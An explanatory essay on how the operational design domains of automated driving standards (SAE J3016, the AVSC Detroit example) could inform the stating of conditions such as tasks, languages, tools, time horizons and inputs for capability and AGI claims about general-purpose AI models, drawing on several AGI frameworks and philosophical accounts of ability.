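# Operating conditions for AI capability claims: what general-purpose models can borrow from the operational design domains of automated driving

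## What is an operational design domain?

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which an automated driving feature is designed to work, including roads, weather, time of day and speed. Engineers state it alongside a level from 0 to 5, which describes how driving is divided between a person and the machine. People outside engineering tend to cite the level without the conditions. For example, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) starts from the premise that the driverless taxis of the American company Waymo are Level 4, a claim about ability that specifies no roads, weather or hours.

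Claims about artificial intelligence often have the same gap. Suppose a developer sincerely announces that its new model writes software as well as a skilled professional. A buyer may still not know which programming languages and tools the claim covers, how long the jobs can be, or how clear the instructions must be.

A person in a city with hard winters who plans to rely on Waymo's cars can't tell from their Level 4 designation whether one will come in a snowstorm. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) is more useful. It reports that, as of October 2025, the company's cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and its engineers were still working on snowier weather.

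Should a claim that an AI model has reached some level of ability come with a written statement of the conditions under which it holds, as a proper claim about an automated driving system does? If so, what should the statement include, how could anyone test it, and can a system with written limits still count as general? Developers of driving systems have worked on their own version of this problem for more than a decade and have drawn several distinctions that AI developers would need.

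### The definition in J3016

The standard text on the subject is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. It is published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, which first issued it in January 2014 and last revised it in April 2021. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is still in its first edition. The 2021 wording remains current, though work on a successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards institute, DIN.

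SAE International defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The definition gives an open-ended list of these conditions, including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Later passages in the SAE document add road type, lighting, lane markings, roadside barriers and median strips, and several of its examples specify a speed.

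One example is a hypothetical vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a hypothetical truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and only on prescribed roads. The first version of J3016 used the term "driving mode" instead of ODD. SAE International dropped that term as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that make up an ODD.

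### Level and conditions as separate axes

The level describes whether the driver or the feature does each driving task. These tasks are steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. There also has to be a fallback, which is a response for when the feature fails or leaves its ODD. The roles at each level are as follows, condensed from SAE International's own summary.

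| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited |
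| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE International calls a system's role "orthogonal" to the conditions in which it plays that role, meaning that either can change without the other. Its example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. A manufacturer can build it for high speeds only, low speeds only or all speeds, and the division of work between driver and system stays the same. A full description would therefore specify both the role and the conditions, but the taxonomy combines them into a single set of levels "for simplicity".

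That simplicity leaves out detail about operating conditions, which the last column describes in one word. From Level 1 to Level 4 the word is "limited", and it applies equally to a feature that parks a car and a taxi service that covers a city. Only Level 5 avoids this problem, because it has no ODD. For Levels 1 to 4, SAE International holds that an accurate description has to identify both the level and the ODD, a combination it calls a usage specification. "Level 4, at low speeds, in designated urban centres" is a usage specification, though an imprecise one until someone names the centres and the speeds.

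Strictly, the level also applies to a feature, not a car. One vehicle may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment depends on which of them is running. Omitting the ODD from "Waymo cars are Level 4" does more harm than assigning the level to the car, which matters little because a vehicle built solely to drive itself has in effect the same level as its feature.

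A service's operating conditions can change a lot while its automation level stays the same, as Waymo's did in autumn 2026. In October, Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that the company was expanding its territory in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, all within a week. In November, Pejakovic (2026), in *Waymo zieht fahrerlose Robotaxis von US-Autobahnen ab*, reported that Waymo was temporarily taking its driverless cars off American freeways. A customer who wants to reach an airport by freeway would care a good deal about the second change. Neither change affects the level, because neither alters who drives or who handles the fallback.

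Because level and ODD are separate axes, a higher level does not necessarily mean a harder technical feat. SAE International gives the example of the driverless shuttles that have carried passengers around airports for decades. They count as Level 4, but their ODD is very simple: a fixed course, physical barriers that keep everybody else out, and protection from the weather. SAE International says that a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in ordinary traffic, including in bad weather, faces "a significantly higher technological bar", even though a person must stand ready to take over from it.

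SAE International says that its levels name different divisions of labour, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. It does not allow fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7, or allow a strong Level 3 feature to be described as a partial Level 4. I doubt that many newspaper readers understand the levels this way, because a scale from 0 to 5 invites ranking. Stating the ODD is the best available way to correct that reading.

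### One domain, many variables

According to SAE International, a feature has only one ODD, even if it has separate limits on weather, roads and hours. The ODD includes as many variables as the feature's maker needs, and the feature operates as designed only when all of them are within their limits at the same time.

In symbols, let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ stand for the conditions at some moment (rainfall, speed, light and so on) and A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ for the permitted range of each. The vehicle is inside its ODD when

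x₁ ∈ A₁ **and** x₂ ∈ A₂ **and** … **and** xₙ ∈ Aₙ.

A vehicle is within its ODD only when every condition is met at once, so perfect visibility does not compensate for a road outside its map. This also makes an ODD smaller than its individual entries suggest. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each within its limits on nine days out of ten. All five hold on only 0.9⁵ of days, or about 59 per cent. Real conditions are seldom independent (snow and poor light tend to arrive together), so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a reader who checks the entries one at a time will usually overestimate how often the vehicle is within its ODD.

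### A written ODD: downtown Detroit

J3016 defines the ODD but does not prescribe how to write one down. The *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) provides a format for doing so, written for fleets of Level 4 vehicles. It was published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme under SAE whose contributing members included Ford, General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen, Lyft and Uber's self-driving unit.

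The method starts from a map. A developer could describe its territory by class of road, "minor arterials" for example, but road authorities apply those labels inconsistently. So the consortium recommends working upwards from specific mapped routes. The developer picks the road network, records its features and local weather, works out which of these the system cannot handle, and then writes a description that a city official or a passenger can follow. The worked example is central Detroit, by day, in fair weather. Its main entries are these:

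| Condition | What the example specifies |
|---|---|
| Area | Downtown Detroit within mapped boundaries, except the area around the police department and the Department of Public Safety |
| Light | Sun at or above the horizon |
| Precipitation | Light rain and light snow, provided the road surface stays within its own limits |
| Speed | 35 mph or less |
| Wind | Up to a strong breeze (31 mph) |
| Lane width | 12 feet or more |
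| Road surface | Wet or dry, with no standing water and no snow cover |
| Connection | Cellular connection required |
| Rush hour | Included |

Most of the everyday words have numerical definitions. In the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's glossary, light rain is at most a tenth of an inch an hour, and light snow leaves visibility of a kilometre or more. The precipitation entry also depends on another row, since falling snow is permitted only if it does not settle. Permitted ranges can therefore depend on one another, which the formula above leaves out.

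The consortium cautions that "moderate rain" in an ODD stands in for the degree to which rain blocks the sensors, and does not imply that the car measures rainfall. The term is meant to give people a reasonable, inexact expectation of when the service will run. An ODD description can thus be useful to the public without recording how the machine makes its decisions.

A second example describes the same district in prose. Its boundaries are Interstate 75 to the north, Interstate 375 to the east, the M-10 highway to the west and Atwater Street along the river to the south. It excludes work zones and allows wind gusts of up to 35 mph, while the table's limit is 31 mph. The two figures may be compatible, since gusts exceed the general wind speed, but neither version explains the difference, so an operator may not know which limit applies.

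A larger problem is that many conditions appear in neither of the format's two columns, one for conditions explicitly inside the ODD and the other for conditions explicitly outside it. Hail is in the consortium's glossary but not in the Detroit example. A cautious reader will assume that unlisted conditions are outside the ODD, but a salesman may not.

### Who decides the level and the domain

Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level of driving automation, drawing on what it knows from design, development and testing. The level expresses what the manufacturer intends the feature to do. Testing alone does not establish the level, because SAE International considers it impossible in practice to specify a complete set of tests that would settle it.

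A feature's level describes how driving is meant to be divided between the feature and the person, even if one of them fails to do its part. A feature designed for Level 5 therefore does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle. A Level 4 prototype with a test driver at the wheel, ready to step in, is still Level 4, because the driver is there for testing and is not part of the finished design. A Level 3 feature remains Level 3 even if the person who should be ready to take over has fallen asleep. For the same reason, the level does not measure how well or how safely the car drives.

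Manufacturers set the ODD, and they consider more than technical limits. A restriction may come from the vehicle's design or, as SAE International notes in a footnote, from business considerations such as revenue potential and risk management. A company might exclude a suburb because its software struggles there or because too few people would pay for rides, and the exclusion would look the same on a map. An ODD therefore shows where the manufacturer is prepared to offer the system, but it is poor evidence of the limits of what the system could do.

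The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium argues that a third party cannot determine the whole of an ODD through testing, because the ODD is part of the product's design. It concludes that manufacturers owe customers, regulators and road operators a description specific enough to use. The consortium's members are manufacturers, who have an interest in writing these descriptions themselves. But the argument seems right as far as it goes, because even a tester who finds a street where the car fails cannot tell from any number of tests what limits its designers intended.

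### From driving features to general-purpose models

A general-purpose model is an AI system trained on a very broad range of material, mainly text and computer code and often images. It can translate a letter, write a program, summarise a contract or answer a chemistry question without separate training for each task. The models behind today's chat assistants are familiar examples. Researchers commonly measure how good a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For longer tasks, developers usually add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory to carry notes from one step to the next, and repeated attempts when something goes wrong.

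A capability claim is a statement that a model can do a kind of task or has reached a named level of ability. Its counterpart to the ODD would be an operating envelope, which states the tasks, languages, tools, time horizons and input conditions within which the claim is supposed to hold. (A time horizon is a length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it.)

Parts of the driving scheme carry over easily. Some AI models resemble the airport shuttle, since a model can reach an expert's score on a closed set of puzzles and still be a less impressive piece of engineering than one that does passable work on whatever an office gives it. The "and" that joins the operating conditions also carries over, but it fits poorly with how people report benchmark results. A score is usually an average over many items, so success on easy ones makes up for failure on hard ones. A lawyer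 with a long document in Polish, badly scanned, needs a model that can handle the length, the language and the scan quality together.

General-purpose models differ from driving features in how they are designed. A team that builds a driving feature chooses a domain and designs for it, and J3016 bases both the level and the ODD on that intention. With a general-purpose model the order is mostly reversed. The developer trains the model first, and then its staff, outside testers and many customers find out what it is good for. Nobody designed it to draft tenancy agreements from photographs of handwritten notes, for example, so people learn whether it can by trying. A model also accepts nearly any request, whereas designers build Level 3 and 4 features to engage only within their ODD.

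This difference can be overstated. AI developers do aim at particular uses, programming above all, and choose training material accordingly. Driving engineers also discover some of their limits late. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's method includes trying the system on the chosen roads to learn what it should avoid. But the difference still matters when testing cannot recover a complete ODD, because the manufacturer can fill in the rest from its own design decisions. For most uses of a general-purpose model no such decisions exist, so an honest envelope would have to rest largely on test results and would cover only what those results support. The Detroit team also begins with a street map, while nobody has a comparable map of the tasks people will bring to a model next year.

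## What conditions do AGI levels and definitions state?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do roughly all the mental work that people can do. Researchers disagree about the details, so several groups have proposed levels or scores that outsiders could use to check a claim to have built one. These proposals are the most likely place to find an existing operating envelope for general-purpose models. Each covers some of the five headings (tasks, languages, tools, time horizons and input conditions), but none covers all of them.

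### Levels without an ODD

The AGI framework closest to the driving standard comes from Google DeepMind. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) cite the SAE levels as a precedent. They argue that standard levels allowed clear discussion of policy and progress in automated driving, and that AGI would benefit from the same. They rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

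| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | None |
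| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, a chess computer | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The placements date from September 2023, so the last column is no guide to current models.

The performance scale of Morris and colleagues borrows from SAE International's driving levels more loosely than it appears to. SAE levels divide up the work of driving, whereas performance levels rate how well a system does a task. Morris and colleagues also have a separate autonomy scale, which is much more like the driving levels. It runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Neither the performance scale nor the autonomy scale has a counterpart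 to the ODD.

In Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI, the generality dimension is the closest equivalent to an operational design domain (ODD), but it has only two values. A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The word "limited" in J3016 is just as coarse, but J3016 requires the ODD to be stated with the level. Morris and colleagues require nothing similar in a rating.

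"Levels of AGI" states one condition carefully. For every level above Emerging, it compares the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible, because almost any model writes better English than a person who speaks none. But the condition covers only the people in the comparison, not which languages the model can work in. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks, and the framework does not specify whether writing in English and writing in Polish count as one task or two.

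That choice can decide the rating. Suppose a model matches the median skilled adult on ten kinds of office work in English, but on only four of them in Polish. A tester who works only in English scores it 10 out of 10. A tester who counts each language separately scores it 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. Morris and colleagues mention a pass mark of 90 per cent without adopting it. Under that rule, the first tester would rate the model a Competent AGI and the second would not.

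Morris and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They leave later work to decide which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, and they want a benchmark that testers keep extending, since nobody can list every task in advance. They also leave open whether the people a system is compared with should be allowed tools. They suggest that the fair comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids. The framework has no rule about the tools a model may use.

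### Potential and deployment

One of the framework's six principles is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". A system earns a rating if it demonstrably can do the required tasks to the required standard, even if nobody has deployed it. This is sensible because deployment depends on law, ethics and public acceptance, and a ban on AI lawyers, for example, would not make any model worse at law.

The distinction also changes forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116.

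An ODD belongs on the deployment side, since it reflects business choices as well as technical limits. But an AGI rating still needs some operating conditions, even if it measures potential rather than deployment. Demonstrations also have conditions, including the choice of prompts, tools and number of attempts. If a model does well only when an expert uses it, its potential depends on having an expert.

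Morris and colleagues rate DALL·E 2, an image generator made by OpenAI, as Expert because it produces better pictures than most people can draw. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that bring out its best work. Its level therefore depends on an input condition, the quality of the prompt. Their remedy is to design benchmarks that approximate deployed performance, which is hard to reconcile with a rule to judge potential. It would be simpler to state the condition with the level, rating DALL·E 2 as Expert with skilled prompting and Competent without it.

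Morris and colleagues do recommend a disclosure that comes close to this. They suggest that model cards for the most advanced models, in which developers describe intended uses and test results, should detail each model's mixture of performance levels. They judged the leading models of 2023, for instance, to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics. A developer who followed this advice would give buyers information on tasks, the first of the envelope's five headings, but the advice does not cover the other four.

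### Ten abilities in place of a task list

Later frameworks replace "most cognitive tasks" with a fixed set of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in mental range and skill. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of research on mental tests, and weights each at 10 per cent of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

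GPT-5's total conceals a very uneven profile:

| Ability | GPT-5's score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model that scores 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile of scores along with the total. They describe their equal weights as one choice among many. If memory storage were left out of the scoring, GPT-5 would have 57 points out of 90, or 63 per cent.

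The paper acknowledges that its illustrative examples are specific to English and are not culturally neutral. Part of the reading and writing score also depends on English spelling, punctuation and usage, so the 57 per cent is in effect a score for English. The abstract gives the figure without that qualification, and most people who repeat it will have read only the abstract.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as "capability contortions", workarounds that mask a weak memory and create an illusion of generality. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's follow-up to its levels, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because a test of the bare model would not represent what people use, and they would give the people in the comparison the same tools. They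 accept the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, and that a history quiz with web access measures searching instead of memory. Both approaches are defensible, but they could give the same model quite different scores, so a score is hard to interpret without a note on which tools were allowed.

Burnell and colleagues also use ten abilities, but a different set that includes attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition. They change the comparison group from skilled adults to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which is a lower bar for specialist work such as law. A system needs to master only one language to show reading comprehension, and they count any others as part of its knowledge. The tests should vary in format, from multiple choice to open answers and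 from single replies to several steps. So far they have illustrated the method with hypothetical systems and published no scores for real ones. They also say a good profile can't replace testing a system on the work it will do in a particular deployment.

Another proposal, *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), measures how far a system directs itself. It summarises OpenAI's internal roadmap as five levels, from "Chatbots" to "Organizations", that track the complexity of the tasks an AI can perform. The labels do not specify a language, tool or duration.

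### Conditions in the test and in the level

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models", so regulators need a way to decide which models qualify. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose one in an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which does not commit the Commission to anything. Their method has four steps:

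1. Choose the domains to test. They pick attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.
2. Label every test question with the level of difficulty it poses in each domain. A language model does this with written rubrics, and a set of more than 16,000 labelled questions already exists.
3. For each domain, find the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, leaving out questions that are harder in some other domain. This is the model's capability level.
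4. Combine the levels, either by averaging them or by counting how many domains reach a threshold.

Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3.

They tried the method on 15 models. With an ordinary average, eight models qualify as general-purpose at a threshold of 3.0, four at 4.0, and only one, OpenAI's o1, at 4.5. A harmonic mean, which penalises a weak domain more heavily, gives the same three counts because most of the models were about equally strong in every domain. The choice of average would matter more for a model with uneven strengths.

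Burden and colleagues favour a threshold of around 4.0, partly because it seems to include models that people already think of as general-purpose, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their results, so on that measure it would narrowly miss. A regulator could therefore move a well-known model into or out of a legal category by changing the threshold slightly.

Of these proposals, this one has the fullest test conditions. Nobody may help the model during the test. Testers fix the settings and prompt format beforehand and choose any tools, which are the same for every model. They also paraphrase questions, add noise and slightly change the formatting. These conditions would help another laboratory repeat the test, but the resulting label, "general-purpose", doesn't include them.

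If a model accepts text, images and audio, testers count the form of input in which it does best, so a model that handles text well can qualify even if it barely understands speech. This rule conflicts with the logic of an ODD, which requires a car to satisfy every condition at once.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, builds conditions into the levels themselves. The name comes from the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract. Chojecki's version runs from Level 0, fixed office automation, to Level 4, full AGI. These are some of the requirements:

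| Level | Tools | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least three, with 60 per cent success or better under mild changes | None |
| 2 | A minimum score for using tools | Seven days of self-improvement in at least one field; seven days at 80 per cent or more of the starting score, without human repairs |
| 3 | At least one new family of tools, which the system must find and install itself | Memory of a project over at least 30 days |

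One input condition is that the system must keep working as interfaces and software libraries change. Level 4 requires the system to match human professionals in every family of tasks, much as SAE Level 5 has an unlimited operational design domain.

Chojecki also avoids the problem of strengths that make up for weaknesses. Each system gets a score from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as planning, memory and generality, and a weighted geometric mean combines them:

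C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W),

where x is the score on an axis, w is its weight and W is the sum of the weights. A zero on any axis makes the whole score zero. With two equally weighted axes at 0.9 and 0.1, an ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. This is closer to the "and" that joins the conditions of an ODD.

The numbers of days measure how long a system keeps improving, working or remembering. They are easily mistaken for time horizons, but a system could run for a month doing only five-minute jobs. Because the scale puts conditions inside the levels, it has no natural place for a system that runs reliably for a month with only two tools. J3016 keeps level and conditions separate, so it could easily describe the driving equivalent. Chojecki's demonstrations use synthetic data, so it is not yet known how well the scale sorts real systems.

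### The five headings compared

| Framework | Tasks | Languages | Tools | Time horizon | Input conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | "Most" non-physical tasks, with the list left open | No rule; English appears as an example | Open for the people compared; no rule for the model | None | No rule, though they discuss prompting skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities, with sample tasks | Examples specific to English | Search counts as a workaround | Some recall over days; no length of job | Text, images and sound; rephrased questions advised |
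| Burnell and colleagues | Ten abilities, with some tests still to build | One is enough for comprehension | Built-in tools allowed; same tools for people | None; response speed measured separately | Varied formats |
| Burden and colleagues | Four domains | None among the test conditions | Set in advance, same for every model | None | Fixed prompts, paraphrases and noise; best form of input counts |
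| Chojecki | Families of tasks that the tester defines | None | Minimum number at Level 1, new family at Level 3 | Days of operation; no length of job | Changing interfaces and libraries |

Time horizon is the weakest column, because none of the five frameworks states how long a job a model must be able to finish. A model that can fix a small bug and one that can carry out a two-week software project could both score well on coding, though an employer would pay very different amounts for them. The language column is nearly as weak, since no framework requires more than one language.

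### One claim, several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines how much the choice of definition matters to a claim that AGI is here. It applies six approaches to a claim typical of the debate from 2023 to 2025, that existing systems are already AGI because they do better than a well-educated adult at many mental tasks.

| Approach | Verdict |
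|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Can certify the claim, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of most paid work | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of AGI | Not certified; systems rated Emerging |
| Full psychological profile, as in *A Definition of AGI* | Not certified |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not certified |
| Refusal to define AGI | No verdict |

Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did all the scoring alone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so these verdicts don't apply to the models of late 2026. Their disagreement is still informative because they assess the same systems. Much of it comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", because the claim doesn't specify whether a system must beat such a person at a selection of tasks or match them on every ability, which is far harder.

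Aguilera Briones argues that claims of this sort leave at least three choices unstated: which people, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. These choices make up much of an operating envelope. Yet the study grades definitions on whether they are testable, general, explicit about autonomy, clear about the standard of comparison, and stable over time. A definition could fully meet all five criteria without specifying languages, tools, or task length.

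The most prominent claims of 2026 were much looser. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

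Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gave a firmer account, reporting that Brockman said Astra qualifies as AGI. Specialists in Australia disputed the claim, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reproduces the whole post. The post gives the type and approximate quantity of Nvidia hardware that trained Astra and the number of chips coming next, but it specifies no task, language, tool, time horizon or input condition.

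If AGI is a spiritual concept, "Welcome to the AGI era" is closer to a slogan than a capability claim, and perhaps it is unfair to expect it to state operating conditions. No list of languages and tools would make it testable. But Kanchwala also reports that OpenAI described Astra as capable of computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and scientific work, which are capability claims. A customer who pays for software engineering can reasonably ask which programming languages the claim covers and how long a job the model can finish.

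## Is a capability claim incomplete without its conditions?

People often make and accept claims about ability without stated conditions. "She can swim" specifies no distance or water temperature, but it is still useful to a sailing instructor. Similarly, a developer who describes a model without mentioning languages or tools has not necessarily made a defective claim. Philosophers have argued about what "can" means since the early twentieth century, and their work helps to show when a claim without conditions is good enough.

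### What "can" leaves out

A person keeps most abilities even when there is no chance to use them. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, gives the examples of Walter, who can walk although he is bound to a chair, and Chip, who can cook although he has no cooking equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) calls these general abilities. A trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from a court. She also has the specific ability to serve when she stands at the line with a racket and a ball, because nothing then prevents her from serving.

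This explains why "can swim" stays true of a swimmer who is tied up. The rope removes the specific ability but leaves the general one. Similarly, a model can still translate Polish while its servers are down. Capability claims are nearly always about general abilities, so they don't need to mention every obstacle that might arise on a particular occasion.

But general abilities differ in the range of circumstances in which a person can exercise them. The philosopher Simon Kittle, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, calls an ability global if that range is wide and local if it is narrow. A tennis player who can serve only on a good court, with little wind and no distractions, has a general ability, since she keeps it while asleep, but it is a very local one. An operating envelope would describe how local a model's ability is, which the word "can" does not indicate.

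Listeners usually infer the conditions of a capability claim from context. Suppose Jane knows how to ride a bike, but thieves have stolen hers. If a cycling club asks whether she can ride, the answer is yes, because the club is asking about her balance and training. A friend who needs her across town in ten minutes is asking about tonight, so the answer is no. On an influential account by the linguist Angelika Kratzer, "can" generally works this way, with context determining which facts the speaker holds fixed.

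When a capability claim is about a person, context supplies the unstated conditions well because we know a lot about people. An employer who hears that an accountant can prepare a tax return will assume that she can also read a slightly crumpled receipt and work for a whole afternoon. Customers have much less experience of AI models, and a model's weaknesses may differ from a person's. The same sentence about a model is therefore less informative, even if it is just as grammatical.

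### What counts as trying

The best-known theory of ability, the conditional analysis, holds that a person has an ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This gets most ordinary cases right, including Walter's if we ignore the rope, but it gives the wrong answer in some cases where a person has the ability and in some where she lacks it.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. The man would succeed in taking one if he chose to, so he passes the test. Yet he can't bring himself to choose one, so it seems wrong to say he is able to take one. Conversely, a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses fails the test, although she surely can sink putts like that.

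Two later revisions take conditions into account. Michael Fara defines an ability "in circumstances C" as a disposition to succeed when one tries in those circumstances. Romy Jaster requires success in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the person intends to act. The golfer meets this requirement by sinking most such putts. To apply it, somebody has to decide which situations are relevant and what proportion is high enough.

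Harding and Sharadin (2024), philosophers at Stanford University and the University of Hong Kong, adapt the conditional analysis to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They leave open whether a model is an agent that can literally try to do anything. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed whenever they are best explained as attempts at the task.

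They offer a simple test of whether a model is attempting a task. Suppose a model is asked for 23 + 34 and answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, but stay the same when the original question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to reply 57 to everything would fail the first check. A model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might answer 57 once, but it would probably give a different answer to the reworded question.

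Harding and Sharadin describe two models that got right answers for the wrong reasons. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples built to defeat those rules. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its correct answers to them were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

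The test doesn't work for every task. In translation, for instance, nearly any change to the input changes the correct output, so there may be no harmless rewording to try. Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers may then have to look at the computation inside the model.

### "Reliably", and the conditions that remain

Harding and Sharadin set no figure for "reliably" because it depends on what is at stake. A few mistakes in addition may be tolerable, whereas a single piece of hate speech may not be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model as able to do a task if, under a fixed computing budget, its probability of success is at least some threshold δ, which separates a stable capability from a lucky guess. Below a second threshold, very close to zero, the task is in effect impossible for the model. Someone still has to choose δ, and a model that succeeds 70 per cent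 of the time has the capability at δ = 0.5 but lacks it at δ = 0.9.

A model's success rate also depends on whether the tester counts only real attempts. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, makes a real attempt at 40 and succeeds at 38. Its success rate is 95 per cent if the tester discards the other 60 outputs, as Harding and Sharadin's procedure requires, and 38 per cent if the tester counts all 100. Harding and Sharadin say that claims deserve less trust when a model attempts only a narrow range of the questions. I would put it more strongly for a customer, because an assistant that refuses or goes off topic hasn't done the work, even if it could have.

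Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They treat nearly everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing each word of output, the scaffold and any filter that blocks unwanted replies. Their definition requires success in at least one set of these conditions, so a model that can do a task only with one elaborate prompt, which took a specialist a week to find, still counts as having the capability.

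Designers intend a driving feature to work in *all* the conditions inside its ODD. Somebody who hears that a model "can" review contracts is likely to assume, similarly, that it will review theirs. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the claim means only that the model would do so in some setup. Stating an envelope would make the claim much stronger, because the model would have to work in all the conditions inside the envelope.

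A claim that a model *has* a capability can be true or false without a list of background conditions, once we know what counts as the task, as success and as reliable. That claim is complete but weak, and the stronger claim that people can depend on the model does need the list.

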